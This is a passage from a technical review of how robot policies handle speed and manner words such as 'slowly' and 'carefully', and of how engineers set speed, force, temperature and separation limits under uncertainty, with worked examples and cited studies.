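Policies do respond to some changes in wording. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions given to two recent policies. Reversing a direction such as "left" or deleting the whole instruction had a strong effect, while using synonyms or naming absent objects had comparatively little. Wulff and Cangelosi didn't test speed words.

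### Instructions about how to do a task

In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish what-level instructions, which name the task ("put the carrot on the plate"), from how-level instructions, which describe how to carry it out ("grasp the carrot by its green end"). They tested five policies in simulation, including two designed to follow instructions more closely.

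A language model watched each failed run and wrote a correction, such as to move the gripper further right before closing it. In a manual check of 50 corrections, 44 identified the real cause of the failure. The robot then retried from the same position with one of four changes: only new random numbers, the correction, the opposite correction, or a neutral request to succeed.

| Policies | New random numbers | Correction | Opposite correction | Neutral sentence | Moved in the stated direction |
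|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 20.9% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 19.7% | 53.5% |
| Retrained on ordinary instructions | 13.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 6.3% | 52.7% |
| Retrained on detailed instructions | 14.4% | 12.1% | 9.6% | 11.8% | 84.4% |

The first four figures in each row are the share of failed runs that succeeded on the second attempt. The published policies succeeded half as often after a good correction as they did when retrying without one, and hardly more often than after the opposite correction. The last column compares the robot's path after a correction with its path after the opposite correction, so a policy that ignored the correction's content would score about 50%.

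For the last row, Park and colleagues added sentences describing the robot's movement in each part of a demonstration but left the demonstrations unchanged. The retrained policies moved in the stated direction much more often. Their overall success rate was 52.8%, close to the 50.9% for policies retrained on ordinary instructions.

The improvement was also limited to directions. In harder tests, the robot had to use the instruction's words to satisfy it. One test put an invisible barrier on one side of a carrot, and the instruction specified the open side. Every successful run passed over the barrier, even with the retrained policies. When told which end of the carrot to grasp, those policies chose the right end in 35.3% of successful runs, compared with 50% for guessing.

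The training text probably explains the difference. Of the 272,662 added sentences, 83.5% included a direction of movement, 0.19% a side to approach from, and 0.004% (about 11 sentences) a part identified by colour. Park and colleagues didn't count or test speed words, so their scores are indirect evidence about "slowly". But they told the model that wrote the sentences not to mention gentleness unless the source text did, so the new data probably contain little about manner either.

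Some information about manner may be lost before the policy receives any instructions, because many policies first compress movements into a small set of codes. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Reconstruction* that the verb describing an action, such as "push" or "sweep", was harder to identify from the codes than from the original movements. Stronger compression generally made it even harder.

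### Turning up "slow" inside the network

A policy built on a language model may represent the meaning of "slow" internally even if the word has little effect in an instruction. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for internal units associated with words about speed, then fixed a group of these units at a high value while the policy ran, without retraining it. In simulation, turning up the "fast" units produced movements 28% larger on average than turning up the "slow" ones.

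Another test used a real arm and a policy trained on 120 demonstrations at different speeds, with no speed words in the instructions. Turning up the "slow" units gave the smallest movements and had more effect than adding "slow" to the instruction. Turning up the "fast" units made little difference, perhaps because the normal pace already counted as fast. To compare the options fairly, the researchers ran only the unmodified commands on the arm and recorded what the policy would have commanded with each modification, so the experiment measured commanded speed rather than how the arm would have moved.

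This method is hard to calibrate because the setting for the units has no physical meaning. Doubling it doesn't halve the speed. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of units can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

### TempoBridge: read the word, then scale the movement

*TempoBridge* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's internal representations only to recognise the speed word. Ordinary code then changes the speed. The method does not modify its base policy, π0.5, which is a successor to the π0 policy in the USB plug test.

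1. Read the instruction. Inside the policy, each word or part of a word becomes a list of 2,048 numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. The researchers added "quickly" and "slowly" to 30 task instructions and averaged the lists for each word, which gave one typical list for "fast" and one for "slow". A word in a new instruction counts as fast or slow if its list is similar enough to one of these. The cut-off is halfway between the average similarity of real speed words and that of ordinary words.
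2. Track the task. In "quickly pick up the cup, then slowly put it down", the speed has to change partway through. A small network uses the camera images and the robot's position to estimate the chance h that the first part has just ended. It combines these chances as F = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…, and the robot switches speed once F reaches 0.5. With chances of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.45, for example, F is 0.53 and the robot switches. It can't switch back.
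3. Scale the movement. The code multiplies each commanded change in the hand's position by 1.3 for fast, 0.7 for slow and 1 if there is no speed word. In the simulated tests, it leaves rotation and gripper commands alone.

Lee and colleagues tested this on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 800 runs for each method. Among successful runs where they could compare speeds, the speeds were in the right order 52.6% of the time for π0.5 alone and 89.7% with TempoBridge. Overall task success was nearly the same, at 93.6% and 92.9% respectively. But on long tasks, TempoBridge's success rate was 4.5 to 5 points lower in all three simulated tests, including one without speed words. It also detected a speed word in two of the 40 ordinary instructions, none of which contained one.

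The tempo score checks only the order of the speeds. In a task with two parts, a run passes if the hand moved faster on average in the "quickly" part than in the "slowly" part. Speeds of 10.1 and 10 cm/s would pass, and so would 100 and 10 cm/s. For a task with one part, the score compares the run with runs that had the opposite word.

A policy that ignored speed words would still get about half of the two-part tasks right. Suppose it always reaches for a cup at 10 cm/s and carries it at 8 cm/s. It passes when told to reach quickly and carry slowly, and fails when the words are swapped. The base policy's 52.6% is therefore close to what it would score by ignoring the speed words.

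A robot can also fail on this score after changing both speeds as asked. If the normal speeds are 10 cm/s for reaching and 5 cm/s for carrying, exact scaling for "slowly reach, quickly carry" gives 7 and 6.5 cm/s, so reaching is still faster than carrying.

The difference between the two speeds was usually large enough to notice, with a median fast-to-slow ratio of 1.58. On a real arm, the part with "quickly" also had the higher median speed in all three tasks, and swapping the words reversed which part was faster.

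No listener judged whether the speed was right in any of these tests. The multipliers of 1.3 and 0.7 were fixed guesses, chosen to be equally far from 1. "Slowly" therefore means 30% below the pace of whoever recorded the demonstrations, which could still be too fast for someone near the robot.

### "Carefully" is not a speed

The researchers also tested the system on four expressions they hadn't used to build it. It recognised "rapidly" and "swiftly" as fast 98.3% of the time and "at a slower pace" as slow 95% of the time, but "carefully" as slow only 57.9% of the time.

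The low figure is partly due to a faulty assumption in the test. "Carefully" means avoiding some harm, and moving slowly is one way to do that. As with "gently", the quantity to limit depends on the task. It is mainly jolts for a full cup and grip force for a raspberry, so the hand can cross the empty space above the bush at normal speed. A single multiplier can't represent these differences, even when the system recognises the word.

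Missing a speed word can still be worse than having no speed control. If TempoBridge finds only one speed word, it applies that speed to the whole task. If someone says "quickly pick up the glass, then carefully put it down" and the system misses "carefully", the robot will put the glass down with movements scaled up by 30%.

Other indirect phrases could cause similar errors, such as "not too fast", which contains "fast", and "take your time", which contains no speed word. The word lists reflect context, so the system might handle both phrases, but the researchers didn't test either. An engineer could have a language model split "carefully" into separate instructions about speed, grip and clearance before the robot moves. When that isn't possible and the system misses a word, the robot should do that part of the task at normal speed.

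### TempoVLA: train on a speed number

*TempoVLA* (Jing, Nie and colleagues, 2026) retrains π0.5 to accept a number for speed, where 1 is the speed of the original demonstrations. Software creates examples at other speeds by editing the existing recordings. For a speed of 1.5, it adds up three consecutive movements and divides the total into two equal ones, so three movements of 1 cm become two of 1.5 cm. For slower speeds, it splits movements into smaller ones. It makes these edits only within stretches of similar motion and keeps the moments when the gripper opens or closes.

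During training, each instruction begins with a phrase such as "Perform the task at 1.5x speed." Two other ways of giving the policy the speed worked about equally well.

The table covers a very wide range of speeds. Actual speed-up is based on the number of steps in successful runs. The last column is the gap between the movement requested in one step and the movement the simulated arm completed.

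| Requested speed | Task success | Actual speed-up | Gap per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 75.8% | 0.28× | 0.9 cm |
| 0.5× | 92.8% | 0.53× | 1.9 cm |
| 1× | 96.6% | 1× | 3.8 cm |
| 1.5× | 96.6% | 1.36× | 5.7 cm |
| 2× | 88.3% | 1.60× | 7.5 cm |
| 4× | 34.3% | 1.63× | 14.6 cm |

The policy worked well between 0.5× and 1.5×. Above 2×, asking for more speed mostly caused failures, because the arm couldn't complete such large movements in time. It also tended to overshoot its target. At 0.25×, the movements were so small that the robot often hovered around an object without grasping it, so an instruction like "as slowly as possible" could keep it from finishing the task.

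Across five tasks on a real arm, the retrained policy succeeded in 88% of runs at normal speed, compared with 80% for a policy trained at one speed. The difference is four successes in 50 runs, which could be chance. Requests for speeds of 0.75×, 1.25× and 1.5× produced actual speeds of 0.63×, 1.29× and 1.48×.

The two designs suit different situations:

| | TempoBridge | TempoVLA |
|---|---|---|
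| Input | speed words | a number |
| New data | 30 task sentences with each speed word, 40 existing demonstrations with the change of phase marked | edited copies of existing demonstrations |
| Training | a small network for tracking the task | the whole policy, on 32 GPUs for the simulated tests |
| Speeds | 0.7×, 1× and 1.3× | anything from about 0.5× to 1.5× |
| Main side effects | fewer successes on long tasks, some misread words | hovering at very low speeds, overshooting at high ones |

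TempoBridge is easier to add to an existing policy. TempoVLA offers finer control, but it needs a separate component to convert "slowly" into a number. This could be a table of words and speeds or a language model. An engineer could also feed the word that TempoBridge recognises into a policy trained like TempoVLA.

Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o choose speeds during the real tasks from camera images, not from a person's words. Success rose to 96%, with an average speed-up of 1.21×. They prompted the model to use 1.5× most of the time, but it rarely did and mostly chose 1× or 1.25×. A number chosen by a language model therefore needs checking even when the prompt is explicit.

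### What scaling a command does not control

Multiplying a command by 0.7 doesn't guarantee 0.7 times the speed. TempoBridge's multipliers have a ratio of 1.86, but the median ratio of actual speeds was 1.58. The policy keeps choosing new movements from what it sees, and the arm may not complete each one.

Even if the speed scales exactly, its consequences may not scale by the same factor. The table below uses the 10 kg arm from the earlier bump example, moving at 40 cm/s. It assumes that the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², so the stopping distance is v × 0.1 + v² / 4, with v in m/s.

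| Word | Speed | Stopping distance | Peak force on a free hand | Peak force on a trapped hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "slowly" | 28 cm/s | 4.8 cm | 57 N | 242 N |
| none | 40 cm/s | 8 cm | 82 N | 346 N |
| "quickly" | 52 cm/s | 12 cm | 107 N | 450 N |

Moving "quickly" raises the robot's speed and collision force by 30%, but its stopping distance by 50%. A robot that keeps only enough distance from a person to stop at its normal speed would then hit them.

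Pressing force can change even more. Suppose a bathing arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 5 N/cm, and the skin is 1 cm below the cloth. A command to move down 2 cm pushes 1 cm past the surface and presses with 5 N. If "quickly" scales that command to 2.6 cm, the arm pushes 1.6 cm past the surface and presses with 8 N, which is 60% harder, even though the person only asked for a faster wipe. Neither TempoBridge nor TempoVLA was tested for this, and the policy might correct some of the extra force after the next camera image.

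When the robot wipes skin, the engineer can scale only the movement along the skin and leave the pressing force to a force controller. The speed limit near a person should apply to the measured speed of the robot's hand, whichever word the policy received.

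## Setting a limit when one error costs more than the other

A robot should often set a limit on speed, force or temperature below its best estimate of where "too fast" or "too hot" begins, because going over the threshold can be worse than staying well under it. Suppose a robot running a bath estimates that the bather will find the water too hot above 40 °C, but the true threshold could easily be a degree or two higher or lower. If the robot aims for 40 °C, the bath will be too hot about half the time. A slightly cool bath is a nuisance, but one that is too hot hurts, so the robot should aim lower. How much lower depends on how much worse one error is than the other and how uncertain the estimate is.

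### The quantile rule

Suppose each degree above the bather's threshold costs a, and each degree below it costs b. Let F(x) be the probability that the threshold is lower than x. If the robot raises its setting x by a tiny amount d, one of two things happens:

- With probability F(x), the water was already too hot, and the cost rises by a × d.
- With probability 1 − F(x), the water was still below the threshold, and the cost falls by b × d.

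The robot should keep raising the setting until the two effects balance, at a × F(x) = b × (1 − F(x)). Solving for F(x) gives:

F(x) = b / (a + b)

The best limit is a quantile, the value that the threshold has a given probability of falling below. If a degree too hot is as bad as a degree too cool, the limit is the 50% quantile, or median, which here is 40 °C. If a degree too hot is nine times as bad, the limit is the 10% quantile. For a threshold that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, that is 40 − 1.28 × 1.5 = 38.1 °C.

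Forecasters have used this rule for decades. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) derives it for people who buy protection against the weather. If a unit of protection costs 1 and a unit of unprotected damage costs 10, the best amount to buy is the 90% quantile of the forecast distribution.

The setting depends heavily on the spread of the estimate. If the standard deviation is 3 °C instead of 1.5 °C, the setting drops to 36.2 °C, and if it is 0.75 °C, the setting rises to 39 °C. A robot that learns more about a bather can therefore run a warmer bath even if its best estimate stays at 40 °C. An engineer who takes the spread from a language model should probably widen it, because models' estimates for vague words vary less than people's. The cost ratio can be less precise, since raising it from 9 to 19 lowers the setting by only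 0.6 °C.

The rule applies when every extra degree of error adds the same penalty. Harm from heat does not grow this evenly near the burn limits, since at 50 °C one more degree halves the time that skin can withstand. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best setting is a related value called an expectile, as *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) explains. For the bath, with the same 9-to-1 ratio, the expectile is 38.7 °C. It is higher than the quantile because squaring also gives heavy weight to very cool baths. For other kinds of penalty, software can calculate the expected penalty of each possible setting and choose the setting where it is lowest.

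### A grip with two unknown limits

A grip can be too weak or too strong. Suppose a robot has to lift a delicate object without knowing exactly how strong or slippery it is. The force below which it slips follows a bell curve with a mean of 3 N and a standard deviation of 0.7 N. The force above which it gets crushed has a mean of 6 N and a standard deviation of 1.5 N.

The quantile rule doesn't fit here, because an egg is either cracked or whole, and each failure has a fixed cost. The expected cost of a grip force F is:

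cost(F) = c_slip × P(slip force > F) + c_crush × P(crush force < F)

Squeezing slightly harder prevents some slips and causes some crushes. The best force is where these changes cancel out, which is where the heights of the two bell curves, each multiplied by its cost, are equal. Writing r for c_crush / c_slip and taking logarithms gives:

(F − 3)² / 0.98 − (F − 6)² / 4.5 = ln(1.5 / 0.7) − ln r

The 0.98 and 4.5 are twice the squared standard deviations. With equal costs, r is 1 and the right side is 0.76. A force of 4.2 N makes the left side 1.47 − 0.72 = 0.75, which is close enough. If crushing costs ten times as much, the right side falls to −1.54, and 3.3 N makes the left side 0.09 − 1.62 = −1.53. (The equation also has a lower solution each time, but that one is a peak in the cost.)

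| Cost of a crush compared with a slip | Best grip | Slips | Crushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 4.8 N | 0.5% | 21% |
| Equal | 4.2 N | 4.3% | 11.5% |
| Ten times | 3.3 N | 33% | 3.6% |

If slipping and crushing are equally bad, the best grip force is slightly below the 4.5 N midpoint. The robot can grip closer to the slip force because that force is less uncertain than the crush force.

Lowering the grip from 4.2 N to 3.3 N prevents about 8 crushes per 100 grasps but adds about 29 slips. Similarly, the measured examples in Exp-Force led to far fewer overestimates but more dropped objects. If a crush is more than about 24 times as bad as a slip, the best choice is to leave the object alone, assuming that not lifting it is as bad as letting it slip.

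No fixed force keeps both slips and crushes below 5%, because the first requires at least 4.15 N and the second requires less than 3.53 N. To do better, the robot has to find out more about the object it is holding.

### When the robot can recover

The robot can start with a weak grip and tighten it whenever the object slips. If it catches every slip and tightens by just enough, it crushes only objects whose crush force is lower than their slip force. The gap between the two forces averages 3 N and, if they are independent, has a standard deviation of √(0.7² + 1.5²) = 1.66 N, so the robot crushes 3.5% of objects. A fixed grip of 3.3 N crushes about as many but also drops a third of the objects. Tightening in large steps raises the crush rate, to 6.5% if the robot overshoots by 0.5 N.

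This works only if the robot can detect a slip in time and the slip does no harm. Wang, Kamat and Bhansali (2026) point out in *SAFE* that crushing is different from slipping. An object usually takes a moment to slide out of the fingers, but by the time a sensor detects a fracture, the object has already cracked and the robot can only stop the crack from getting worse.

Wang and colleagues put two thin vibration sensors on one soft finger and trained a classifier to tell slips, fractures and normal contact apart. Their controller works like this:

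1. Close lightly until the fingers touch the object.
2. Try a small lift.
3. If the object slips, lower it, loosen the grip and close again with 1.2 times the motor current. If it fractures, give up.
4. Once a test lift succeeds, pick the object up fully. From then on the robot can't let go, so it makes only small adjustments.

Over 46 attempts, the adaptive controller succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 71.7% for a fixed low current and 60.9% for a fixed high one. The low current lifted every eggshell but never the 547 g water bottle, and the high current did the opposite. The adaptive controller lifted all ten eggshells, and it lifted the bottle three times out of four. The tests didn't include a medium fixed current, which might have narrowed the gap. The adaptive method can also be slow. It needed 13 test lifts for a glass beaker coated with soap.

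The controller in *Control Architecture for Safe Grasping of Fragile Objects* (2026) tightens the robot's grip when the sideways force on the fingertip grows, which usually happens just before an object slides. It works without information about the object's weight or friction.

Recovery lowers the best starting force because it makes the average slip less harmful. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a drop is as bad as a crush, the robot catches 90% of slips, and a caught slip is a twentieth as bad as a drop, allowing for the time and the risk of a firmer second grip. An average slip is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145 times as bad as a drop. This makes a crush about seven times as bad as an average slip, and the best starting force falls from 4.2 N to about 3.5 N.

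A robot should start with a light grip on an empty foam cup, since the cup dents easily and nothing happens if it falls a centimetre onto the table. It should grip a pan of hot oil firmly from the start, even if the person said "pick it up gently". A small slip could tilt the pan and burn someone before the controller reacts, and a steel handle can take as much force as most grippers can produce. A foam cup full of hot coffee dents easily and could also burn someone if it slips, so the sensible choice may be to support it from below or ask someone to put a lid on it.

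Whether a slip is harmless can also change during a task. Letting a cup slip just above the table is fine, but letting it slip over somebody's lap may not be. The robot should finish its test lifts before it carries anything over a person.

### How close is too close

If a robot stays too far away, it wastes time, and if it comes too close, it may hit someone. Engineers of industrial robots deal with this by calculating a protective separation distance. If a person comes closer than this, the robot has to slow down or stop. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

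S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The example below assumes an arm moving at 50 cm/s. As in the earlier stopping-distance example, it reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², so it stops 0.25 seconds after braking starts.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | how far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 + 0.25) s | 56 cm |
| S_r | how far the robot moves before it brakes | 0.5 m/s × 0.1 s | 5 cm |
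| S_s | how far the robot moves while braking | 0.5² / (2 × 2) m | 6 cm |
| C | how far a body part can reach in before the sensor notices it | 8 × (40 − 14) mm | 21 cm |
| Z_d | uncertainty about the person's position | assumed | 10 cm |
| Z_r | uncertainty about the robot's position | assumed | 1 cm |
| S_p | | | 99 cm |

The standard walking speed is 1.6 m/s, and the formula for C applies to a flat sensing field that can detect objects 40 mm wide. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) got about 80 cm in a similar calculation for a small arm, using the same speed.

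The robot's own movement accounts for only 11 cm of the 99. Another 32 cm comes from the last three terms, which allow for imperfect sensing. The formula adds them in full instead of letting errors cancel out, and it assumes that the person walks straight at the robot. Both choices are reasonable when a collision is much worse than a delay.

Processing time also adds to the separation distance. In every extra 0.1 seconds, the person can walk another 16 cm and the robot can move another 5 cm. Bricher and Müller tested four ways of finding people in camera images. The most precise had a depth error of 15 cm but could take up to 0.81 seconds, during which a person can walk 1.3 m. Another had a depth error of 21 cm but took at most 0.31 seconds. The faster method allows a shorter separation distance, despite its larger error.

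Even if the arm barely moves, the person's reaction-time distance and the sensing terms in the formula add up to about half a metre, which is awkward for a robot that has to hand someone a cup. To come closer, the robot has to move slowly enough that a collision would be acceptable. In Bricher and Müller's factory test, that meant 5 cm/s near the head, 10 cm/s near the hands and 20 cm/s near the thighs. A robot can therefore safely follow the request "come close" if it also lowers its speed limit.

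These rules are for factories. A separate standard covers home robots, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is the final draft of that standard's new edition.

### Limits learned from data

The grip example assumed two bell curves, which an engineer may have no reason to trust. Conformal prediction sets a limit from measurements without assuming the shape of the curve. Suppose an engineer squeezes 99 raspberries until each one leaks, and ranks the forces from lowest to highest. If the next raspberry is of the same kind, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking that includes it. It is weaker than the fifth-weakest of the original 99 in only five of those positions. So if the robot never squeezes harder than the fifth-lowest force measured, it has at most a 5% chance of making the next raspberry leak.

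With n measurements and an acceptable risk α, the limit is the k-th lowest force, where k is α × (n + 1), rounded down. A 5% limit takes at least 19 measurements and a 1% limit at least 99. With fewer, k is zero and the method gives no limit.

The guarantee depends on the measurements being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new raspberry could just as well have been any of the old ones. A limit set using firm June raspberries won't hold for soft August ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave all weaken the guarantee in use. The limit itself can also weaken it, since *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that new safety margins change how the machines behave, and so change the data.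 For example, if a robot slows down around people, they may start to stand closer to it.

Even when the assumption holds, 5% is an average over all the raspberries, so the robot might crush almost none of the firm ones and a third of the ripe ones. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) makes the related point that such guarantees don't cover the worst case, and suggests switching to a more conservative rule whenever the robot's estimates seem unreliable.

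An engineer also has to check which error the guarantee covers. The failure detector in *Foundational World Models* sets its alarm threshold using only successful runs, which limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many real failures it will catch. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a controller to limit the opposite error, in this case accepting a movement that spills a bottle. The second kind of guarantee is more useful when a missed failure is worse than a false alarm.

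*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method from yes-or-no failures to average costs, as long as moving the setting in the cautious direction never raises the cost. Grip force breaks this condition because a weaker grip crushes less but slips more. The paper proves that without the condition, the average cost can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible cost. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee can depend on stability instead, which roughly means that one more measurement barely changes the setting. It is simpler to set an upper limit on force from crush data and a lower limit from slip data. If the lower limit is above the upper one, as in the 5% calculation for the grip, no fixed force satisfies both.

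### What too much caution costs

An overcautious robot fails at its job, as Tabero's simulated robot did almost half the time with the lightest setting for "gently".

Caution also takes time. In Bricher and Müller's test, an arm tightened three screws while a person worked on the same engine block. The arm took 35 seconds when it always moved at the lowest safe speed, 27 seconds with a laser scanner that let it speed up when nobody was near, and 23 seconds with the best camera methods. The test involved only one person and one task. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) attributes some unnecessary stops to the usual assumption that people walk at a constant speed, and uses people's acceleration to predict the distance more accurately.

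A larger safety zone doesn't always slow the robot down, though. According to *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026), a larger zone permits a higher speed, but people who are just passing through it stop the robot more often. For the arm in the table, shrinking the zone from 99 to 80 cm would cut the permitted speed from 50 to 33 cm/s. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many people walk past.

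Bajrami and colleagues therefore recorded where people walked around two factory robots over several shifts, then calculated how often each possible zone would have stopped the robot. For one robot, they proposed reducing the distance from 1.74 m to 1.44 m, which still met the separation requirement. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two sites, but with so few sites, other changes may have contributed.

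The greatest danger of a cautious limit is that people may switch it off. DGUV describes a German report on factory machines for which about 1,000 experts estimated that people had disabled protective devices, permanently or at times, on at least 37% of stationary machines. One reason was to make work simpler or faster. Most of the machines were fairly new, and in some cases the supplier had explained how to disable the devices. The data are from 2003 to 2005 and don't cover home robots, but a carer would have the same motive to get around a force limit that prevents a proper wash. That could leave the robot with no limit at all, which is worse than a slightly generous one.

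### Limits that a request cannot move

Users should generally be able to raise comfort limits by asking. But some limits should stay fixed whatever anyone says, because a request is poor evidence that a dangerous force is safe.

People can't judge newtons, and small requests add up. If "moderately harder" adds 30%, five such requests take a wipe from 4 N to about 15 N. The robot may also mishear, or a model may misread "not so hard". The person giving the instruction isn't always the one who gets hurt. For example, a carer might tell the robot to scrub harder while the person in the bath can't easily object. Someone else might also be sending the commands. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard adds cybersecurity requirements.

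The main drawback of a fixed limit is that it has to suit everybody, so it will be too low for a sturdy person who wants a firm scrub. Using two limits avoids most of this problem. A comfort limit, say 6 N, changes at the user's request. A hard limit, say 15 N, is based on evidence about injury and is well above the force of ordinary use (both numbers are made up). Industrial limits based on pain are too high to serve as the hard limit for a frail person. If users often reach the hard limit, an engineer or clinician should review it and change it only after testing.

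Bajrami and colleagues split the work in much the same way. Their camera system only proposes a new zone, and a safety engineer decides whether to adopt it. If the system maps people's movements incorrectly, its proposal will be worse, but the existing protection will still work. The companies wouldn't have allowed the system into their factories otherwise. A language model could likewise suggest a new hard limit for an engineer to consider.

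A hard limit can cause harm too if it takes effect at the wrong moment. If the robot may not grip with more than 10 N but needs 12 N to hold the pan of oil it is already carrying, obeying the limit means dropping the pan. Before lifting the pan, the robot has to check that the force it will need, plus a margin for slips, is within the limit, and refuse the task if it isn't.

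## Learning one user's thresholds

People differ a good deal in the distance, speed and pressure they find comfortable. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, people stopped an approaching humanoid robot at 62 to 66 cm on average when its arms were down. But in a fifth of these trials they stopped it more than 88 cm away, and in about 8% more than 110 cm away. A robot that always approached to the average distance would bother many people.

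In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers*, Gupte, Suissa and Edan (2023) let 30 people tune the speed, location and effort of a robot's handovers. The participants used the wide range of available settings, and each ended up with their own combination.

Some of these preferences seem fairly stable. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, drivers chose a comfortable speed, averaging 99 km/h when they drove themselves and 96 km/h when the car was partly automated. The two choices correlated at 0.89, so people who drove faster than others also tended to want the automated car to go faster.

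Users may not want a machine to copy the way they do a task themselves. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* cites two studies in which drivers did not necessarily prefer a car that matched their own driving style. A style can also combine several quantities. *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style* (Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2017) found that some drivers follow the car ahead closely but jerkily, while others stay further back and drive smoothly. A bathing robot can therefore use how someone washes their own arm as a reasonable first guess, but it still has to find out how that person wants to be washed.

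### Changing a movement by voice

The simplest way to find out is to let the person complain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, built BRIDGE, a system that lets people change a robot's position, speed and force by voice while it is helping them. It works like this:

1. When the person finishes speaking, the robot pauses and sends the words to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The model also receives the previous exchange and a list of points on the robot's path, with the nearest body part to each.
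2. The model returns a multiplier for each quantity that should change, and a sentence for the robot to say, such as "I'm decreasing the pressure by half."
3. The robot speaks the sentence, updates its path and carries on. The whole pause lasts 1.7 seconds on average.

A plain "slower" halves the speed and a plain "faster" doubles it, because Wang and colleagues found a factor of two easy to notice. The model picks a smaller change for "slightly" and a larger one for "much", up to about threefold. Degree words act as multipliers here too, but the model chooses each factor. It has no access to the current speed or force, so it can't distinguish between doubling the force from 1 to 2 N and doubling it from 10 to 20 N.

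A request can also apply to one part of the body. For "press harder near my wrist", the software calculates the multiplier at a distance d from the wrist as:

multiplier = 1 + (k − 1) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here k is the factor the model outputs and σ is 7 cm. If k is 2, the force doubles at the wrist, rises by 61% at 7 cm away and by 14% at 14 cm, so it hardly changes at the elbow.

BRIDGE asks a question when it can't tell what to change. If someone says "This doesn't feel good", the robot keeps its current settings and asks an open question that doesn't mention speed or pressure, so the user decides what to adjust. It has little reason to ask how much to adjust, since a plain "harder" already has a default amount. The prompt also lists "I'm sore" as an irrelevant remark to ignore, which seems a mistake because the robot is rubbing the user's arm and could be causing the soreness.

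Wang and colleagues tested BRIDGE with 18 people aged 74 to 90, only two of whom had any experience with autonomous robots. The participants moved a scratching tool from the wrist to the upper forearm, sped up a spoon that was bringing them applesauce too slowly, and adjusted the pressure of a dry washcloth on the forearm. They did each task with BRIDGE, with a silent version that made the same kinds of changes, and with a version that paused when they spoke but changed nothing.

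With either working version, people got the scratching tool close to its target and made the spoon move three to four times faster. Spoken feedback made the robot seem more interactive and its changes easier to notice, and made people more confident that it had understood them. It did not significantly affect how much control they felt or how successful they thought they had been. All 18 said they preferred BRIDGE. They welcomed the questions it asked in response to 17% of their remarks, but had mixed opinions of its confirmations, which one person expected to become annoying over time.

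In the washing task, people did not rate their success significantly lower when the force never changed, and some said they had felt the changes they asked for. A user's "That's better" is therefore weak evidence about force, and the robot should check its own sensor before recording a new setting as the person's preference.

The study doesn't show whether halving is what people mean by "slower". Wang and colleagues didn't compare different factors, and they tested each person in a single session. An engineer could check the robot's logs to see whether people often follow "slower" with "a bit faster", which would mean the default change is too big. BRIDGE keeps only the latest exchange, so it adjusts the current movement without learning a limit it could use next time.

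### Working out a limit from remarks

To learn a limit, a robot can keep a probability for each possible value and update these probabilities after every remark. Suppose a mobile robot brings someone drinks, and the highest speed that person finds comfortable is 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 m/s. Before the person says anything, each limit has a probability of 20%. Suppose also that the person's remarks are wrong 10% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives:

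new probability = old probability × probability of the remark if that limit is true, divided by the total for all limits

The robot approaches at 0.4 m/s and the person says "too fast". This remark has a probability of 0.9 if the true limit is 0.2 or 0.3 m/s, where it is correct, and 0.1 if the limit is 0.4 m/s or higher, where it is a mistake. The robot slows to 0.3 m/s and the person says "fine", which is correct for every limit except 0.2 m/s.

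| Limit (m/s) | Start | × "too fast" at 0.4 | Product | After first remark | × "fine" at 0.3 | Product | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 42.9% | 0.1 | 0.043 | 7.7% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 42.9% | 0.9 | 0.386 | 69.2% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 4.8% | 0.9 | 0.043 | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 4.8% | 0.9 | 0.043 | 7.7% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 4.8% | 0.9 | 0.043 | 7.7% |
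| Total | 100% | | 0.42 | 100% | | 0.557 | 100% |

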